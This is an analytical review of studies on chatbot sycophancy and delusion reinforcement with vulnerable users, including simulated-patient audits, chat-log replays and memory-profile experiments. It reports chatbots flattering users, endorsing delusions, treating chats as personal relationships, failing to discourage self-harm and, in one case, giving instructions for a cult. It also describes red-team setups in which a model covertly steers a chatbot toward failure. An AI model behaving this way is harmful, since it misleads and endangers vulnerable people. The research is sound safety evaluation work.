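Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a franker one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher and were keener to use it again. The results barely changed after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible.

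The experiment used low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, so it provides little evidence about how chatbots respond to someone close to a psychotic episode. It does show that chatbots give ordinary users with ordinary problems a good deal of unearned approval, but they could still give vulnerable users more.

### Simulated patients and healthy controls

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues compared the two groups in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). In their system, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the replies. They tested nine models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and one from Meta.

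Each simulated user had one of five conditions: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The researchers ran every combination of condition, aim and chatbot three times, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and was told to draw the chatbot into a failure without revealing that it was trying to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures. The main measure was "concerning behaviour", where 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

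Users with psychosis and mania got the most concerning replies, and users with OCD got the least concerning. Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models also played the user and the judge, which could have biased the results in Claude's favor, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score (1.9) when GPT-5 took over both roles. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

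For comparison, the researchers ran 18 conversations per model with a psychologically healthy user who had the same six aims. The replies were significantly less concerning (p < 0.001). Weilnhammer and colleagues say this confirms that the risks were specific to vulnerable users, not a general property of chatbots. That goes too far, because the instructions gave the healthy and vulnerable simulated users very different things to talk about.

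| Aim | User with psychosis | Healthy user |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a belief confirmed | Suspects that someone is watching or signalling to them, and points to coincidences | Has made a mistake at work or had an awkward moment |
| Getting permission for a risk | Wants to confront the people they think are persecuting them | Wants to quit a job or overspend |
| Relying on the chatbot | Trusts almost nobody else and seeks a secret alliance with it | Gradually treats it as a main source of support |
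| Glorifying an unhealthy state | Sees their suspicions as a special gift | Sees overwork or perfectionism as proof of virtue |

A chatbot that agreed equally often with a healthy user and a vulnerable one would still get a worse score with the vulnerable user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it agrees with 60 per cent of what each user says, and that higher scores are worse. Disagreeing always scores 1, agreeing that an awkward moment was a disaster scores 2, and agreeing that the neighbours are sending signals scores 8. The average score would be 1.6 for the healthy user and 5.2 for the vulnerable one.

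SIM-VAIL's scoring rules widen the gap further. They count validation and reassurance as concerning only when they do something harmful, such as endorsing an unhealthy belief or discouraging someone from seeking help. Telling a healthy person that it's fine to cancel dinner would be harmless, but the same words to a depressed person who has been skipping therapy could score badly. This is sensible in a safety test, but it makes the score depend on a reply's likely effect on the user, which all three explanations predict will be worse for vulnerable people.

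Weilnhammer and colleagues offer an explanation close to uniform sycophancy. They suggest that training reinforces supportive habits because most people benefit from them, and that the same habits harm people with a particular illness.

The automated scores are also fairly rough. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the automated ones (r = 0.49), though the doctors agreed with each other slightly less (r = 0.41).

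### How risk grew during the conversations

The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. Some conversations went wrong at the start and stayed that way, while others worsened gradually, recovered, or remained safe throughout. The simulated user pushed for a failure the whole time and could adapt to each reply, so the rise doesn't show that longer conversations alone made the chatbots behave worse.

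Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore went back to the first seriously concerning reply in each of 518 conversations and changed one message. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make the same person sound less certain and more open to help. The chatbot's new reply was far less concerning than the one it gave when it answered the original message a second time. In the other experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. Its later replies improved by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the improvement hadn't faded after five more turns.

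The simulated user had the same illness in both versions of each conversation, so changing the wording of a single message was enough to change the replies. This suggests sycophancy in the first experiment and context amplification in the second. Targeting is still possible, because a person who sounds less certain and more willing to accept help also shows fewer signs of being ill.

### The same distress, with and without a delusion

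*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) matched its conversations more closely, but it varied whether the user had a delusional belief. The researchers created 30 simulated people from features of 40 real case reports. Each had 16-turn conversations in two versions. In one, the user became increasingly distressed and by the end was talking about self-harm or harming someone else. In the other, the user showed the same distress but also had a delusional belief, for instance that the chatbot was a sentient or godlike being.

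The six models recognised the distress about equally often whether or not it came with a delusion. But when it did, some were up to 4.5 times less likely to suggest professional help or other support. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, responded to a disclosure of self-harm by identifying the risk and offering help. When the self-harm was part of a delusion, the same model described it as meaningful and didn't intervene.

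The models differed widely in how often they confirmed the delusion to any degree. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, the larger of two Llama models in 41 per cent, and three smaller models from various developers in 53 to 61 per cent.

These results count against the simple form of targeting, in which any sign of distress makes a chatbot less careful, because distressed users without delusions got more help. Aquilina and colleagues also found that failures were associated with gradual acceptance of the user's premises and not with emotional warmth, as context amplification would predict. However, a delusion is itself a sign of vulnerability, probably a clearer one than distress, so a model that misled people more because they seemed psychotic would also have done worse in the second version.

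The same difficulty affects simpler, single-prompt tests. Aquilina and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shen and colleagues as evidence that delusional prompts are far more likely than others to get an inappropriate reply. But delusional prompts differ from the others in both the claim and the signs of illness, so the comparison can't separate context amplification from targeting. It also can't rule out uniform sycophancy, because agreement that would be harmless in reply to an ordinary message is inappropriate when the message is delusional.

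### When the user is plainly ill

Sometimes signs of illness make a chatbot more careful. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier study of simulated conversations, describes a user who had become attached to a chatbot and spoke of joining it in its world. The chatbot refused to take the name the user had given it or to act as the user's soulmate. It said that the talk of joining it sounded like a thought of self-harm, and gave contact details for professional help. As the delusion grew, the chatbot's advice became more urgent, and by the twelfth turn it was telling the user to ring an emergency number immediately.

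If chatbots selectively misled vulnerable users, we would expect the opposite. The example does fit the persistence that Mehta and colleagues found in the chat logs, but this chatbot had started out firm, so it kept repeating the warnings.

The models were much less careful when the danger was only implied. In another scenario from *The Psychogenic Machine*, the user asked for help with what looked like a commune or retreat but was in fact a cult. Every model did badly, and one gave clear instructions.

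A comparison of two other tests suggests the same thing. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 plays an open-minded "seeker" who is quick to trust and easy to influence. The article reports that scores in 2025 ranged from 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to more than 86 for GPT-5 and o3, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. *AI induced psychosis* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well on the post's own test, which simulated users with psychosis. The post concludes that Claude is vulnerable to one type of persona but not the other.

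If Claude misled people more because they seemed ill, its scores should have been reversed. But the seeker is designed to be gullible, so a critic could say that Claude was responding to gullibility. Spiral-Bench can't test this because it has no sceptical character who raises the same ideas. It measures how far a model will go along with a suggestible person, and any of the three explanations could account for a bad score.

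Recognising a problem also isn't enough to make a model act on it. Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess the user's distress before each reply, which made the replies safer in conversations without delusions but not in those with them. Having the models check for delusional beliefs and recommend how to respond helped more. Even then, they intervened less often than in the conversations without delusions, and the weakest models didn't reliably spot the delusions. ChatGPT failed Brooks in the same way when he told it about his brother's worries.

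### What a long history adds

Most of these tests are short compared with a real delusional spiral. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), whose ranking of models came up in connection with Brooks, used much longer conversations. The simulated user believed that observable reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers examined the models' behaviour at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116.

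If a chatbot were equally sycophantic at all times, the length of the history should make little difference. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits Nicholls and colleagues with showing that accumulated context makes models' behaviour diverge, but criticises their study for including only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The study's design can separate the effect of a long history from a fixed level of sycophancy, but it can't separate context amplification from targeting, because after 116 turns a model has both a longer story to continue and far more information about the user.

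Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real histories instead. They took 589 passages of about 20 messages each from the chat logs of 18 people who had come to harm. The logs came from the same collection as those in the earlier chat-log study. After each user message, the model being tested replied to the original conversation up to that point. Its replies were never added to the conversation, so every model responded to the same text.

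The researchers then added more of the original conversation before some passages. Among replies to users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent with 350 extra messages. After the researchers adjusted for bad replies in the extra text that the chatbots might have imitated, another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that treated the exchange as a personal relationship by about 6 points. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

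The added history led to more delusional replies without a measurable increase in sycophancy scores. Those scores should have risen too if long conversations caused such replies by making chatbots more flattering, so the result fits context amplification better. However, as in the simulated conversations, the extra messages contained personal details as well as more of the delusion.

In the simulated conversations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), the growth in delusion-related language also depended on the theme, and was strongest for scepticism about reality and compulsive reasoning.

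### Memory and user profiles

Researchers can test the effect of memory by asking a chatbot the same question with and without information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 38 students, who used a chatbot for whatever they liked over about two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of quarrels, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They had adapted the accounts from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, and again its users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong. Each model answered the questions under four conditions: alone, after a long stretch of unrelated text, after a student's real conversations, and with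 a memory profile, which was a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. The increases in the table are in percentage points, and a dash means the paper reports no increase.

| Model | Sycophantic replies to the question alone | After unrelated text | After the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
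| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, the profile had a far larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may explain this more than the personal details do. If so, a product that instructs its model to use its memory of the user could become more sycophantic with everyone.

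The effect of the unrelated text is surprising, because it consisted of artificial conversations about facts and writing tasks and didn't mention the student or the quarrel. It gave the models no unusual ideas to continue and no cues about the user, so neither context amplification nor targeting can explain the increase. Almost any long text seems to make some models more likely to agree, which would expose heavy users to more sycophancy, whoever they are. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish after many of the longer texts and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

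Jain and colleagues also found no significant difference in how sycophantic the advice was by students' gender, political views or how accurately a model had inferred their personality. ELEPHANT, an earlier study, had found models less sycophantic in personal advice when the person asking was a man. Jain and colleagues had only 38 students, so they could easily have missed a modest difference, and they did not compare students by mental health.

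A second part of the study shows that models can fit an answer to a particular person. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained possible government policies on ten political topics, and students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Giving a model a student's conversations made no difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. So a commercial model can infer something about a user from unrelated conversations and adjust what it tells them. Targeting would also require this ability, but this result isn't targeting, because the models weren't misleading susceptible people more than others.

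This design could test targeting directly if the two profiles differed only in a sign of vulnerability and the user asked about a suspicion instead of a quarrel. Williams and colleagues made such a comparison in the laboratory, but with a model they had trained on user approval. Jain and colleagues didn't vary vulnerability in this way. They also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies don't open their memory features to this kind of testing.

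### Models of 2026 and the end of GPT-4o

Moore and colleagues tested several 2026 models on the passages from harmed users' logs. The table shows the share of replies with delusional content, such as endorsements of the user's belief, and the share that treated the exchange as a personal relationship.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Personal relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% | 67.0% |
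| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The original conversations are a poor baseline because the researchers chose these passages for their bad replies. A model can answer the same message differently each time, and the selection favoured the occasions when it answered badly. That helps to explain why GPT-4o did much better when rerun on the same text. In the fairer comparison, between the two sets of new replies, GPT-5.4 still produced less than a third as many delusional replies as GPT-4o.

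Newer models have not improved consistently. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, gave delusional replies only 32.3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 treated the exchange as a personal relationship in 27.0 per cent of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the user talked about harm, GPT-5.4 discouraged it 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 per cent in the original conversations.

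The gap between Grok and GPT-5.4 also limits how much context amplification can explain. Both models received the same transcripts, so their scores should have been close if the conversation alone determined the reply. The newspaper's model swap with Brooks's transcript was the same kind of test, but here there were far more passages and the choice of model made a large difference. Like the swap, this test can't detect targeting, because the transcripts still contained the users' personal cues.

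The gap between GPT-5.4's 15.6 per cent and GPT-5.5's result of under 5 per cent in *Lost in Delusion* may reflect differences between the models and in how the tests define delusional replies. The set-up probably matters too. GPT-5.5 wrote all the chatbot's replies from the first message, so a sensible early answer could help keep later ones sensible, whereas GPT-5.4 had to take over from a chatbot that had often already endorsed the delusion.

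Most of these tests use the programming interface, without the company's hidden instructions or the user's stored memories that come with ChatGPT's website and app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the website with the programming interface, using 14 opening messages and 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Two people graded every turn. The results differed widely between the two routes. On the website, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The same model on the programming interface gave different results two months later, so any of these scores may go out of date quickly.

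The published version of the Vanderbilt records study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, months before the study came out.

Moore and colleagues nevertheless ran GPT-4o alongside GPT-5.4 for a paper dated August 2026, so researchers may still be able to use GPT-4o through the API. If so, they could run the matched comparison missing from the Brooks case, though it would only partly show what happened in 2025. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times that spring, and an outside tester can't restore the version, hidden instructions and stored memories behind any one user's conversation.
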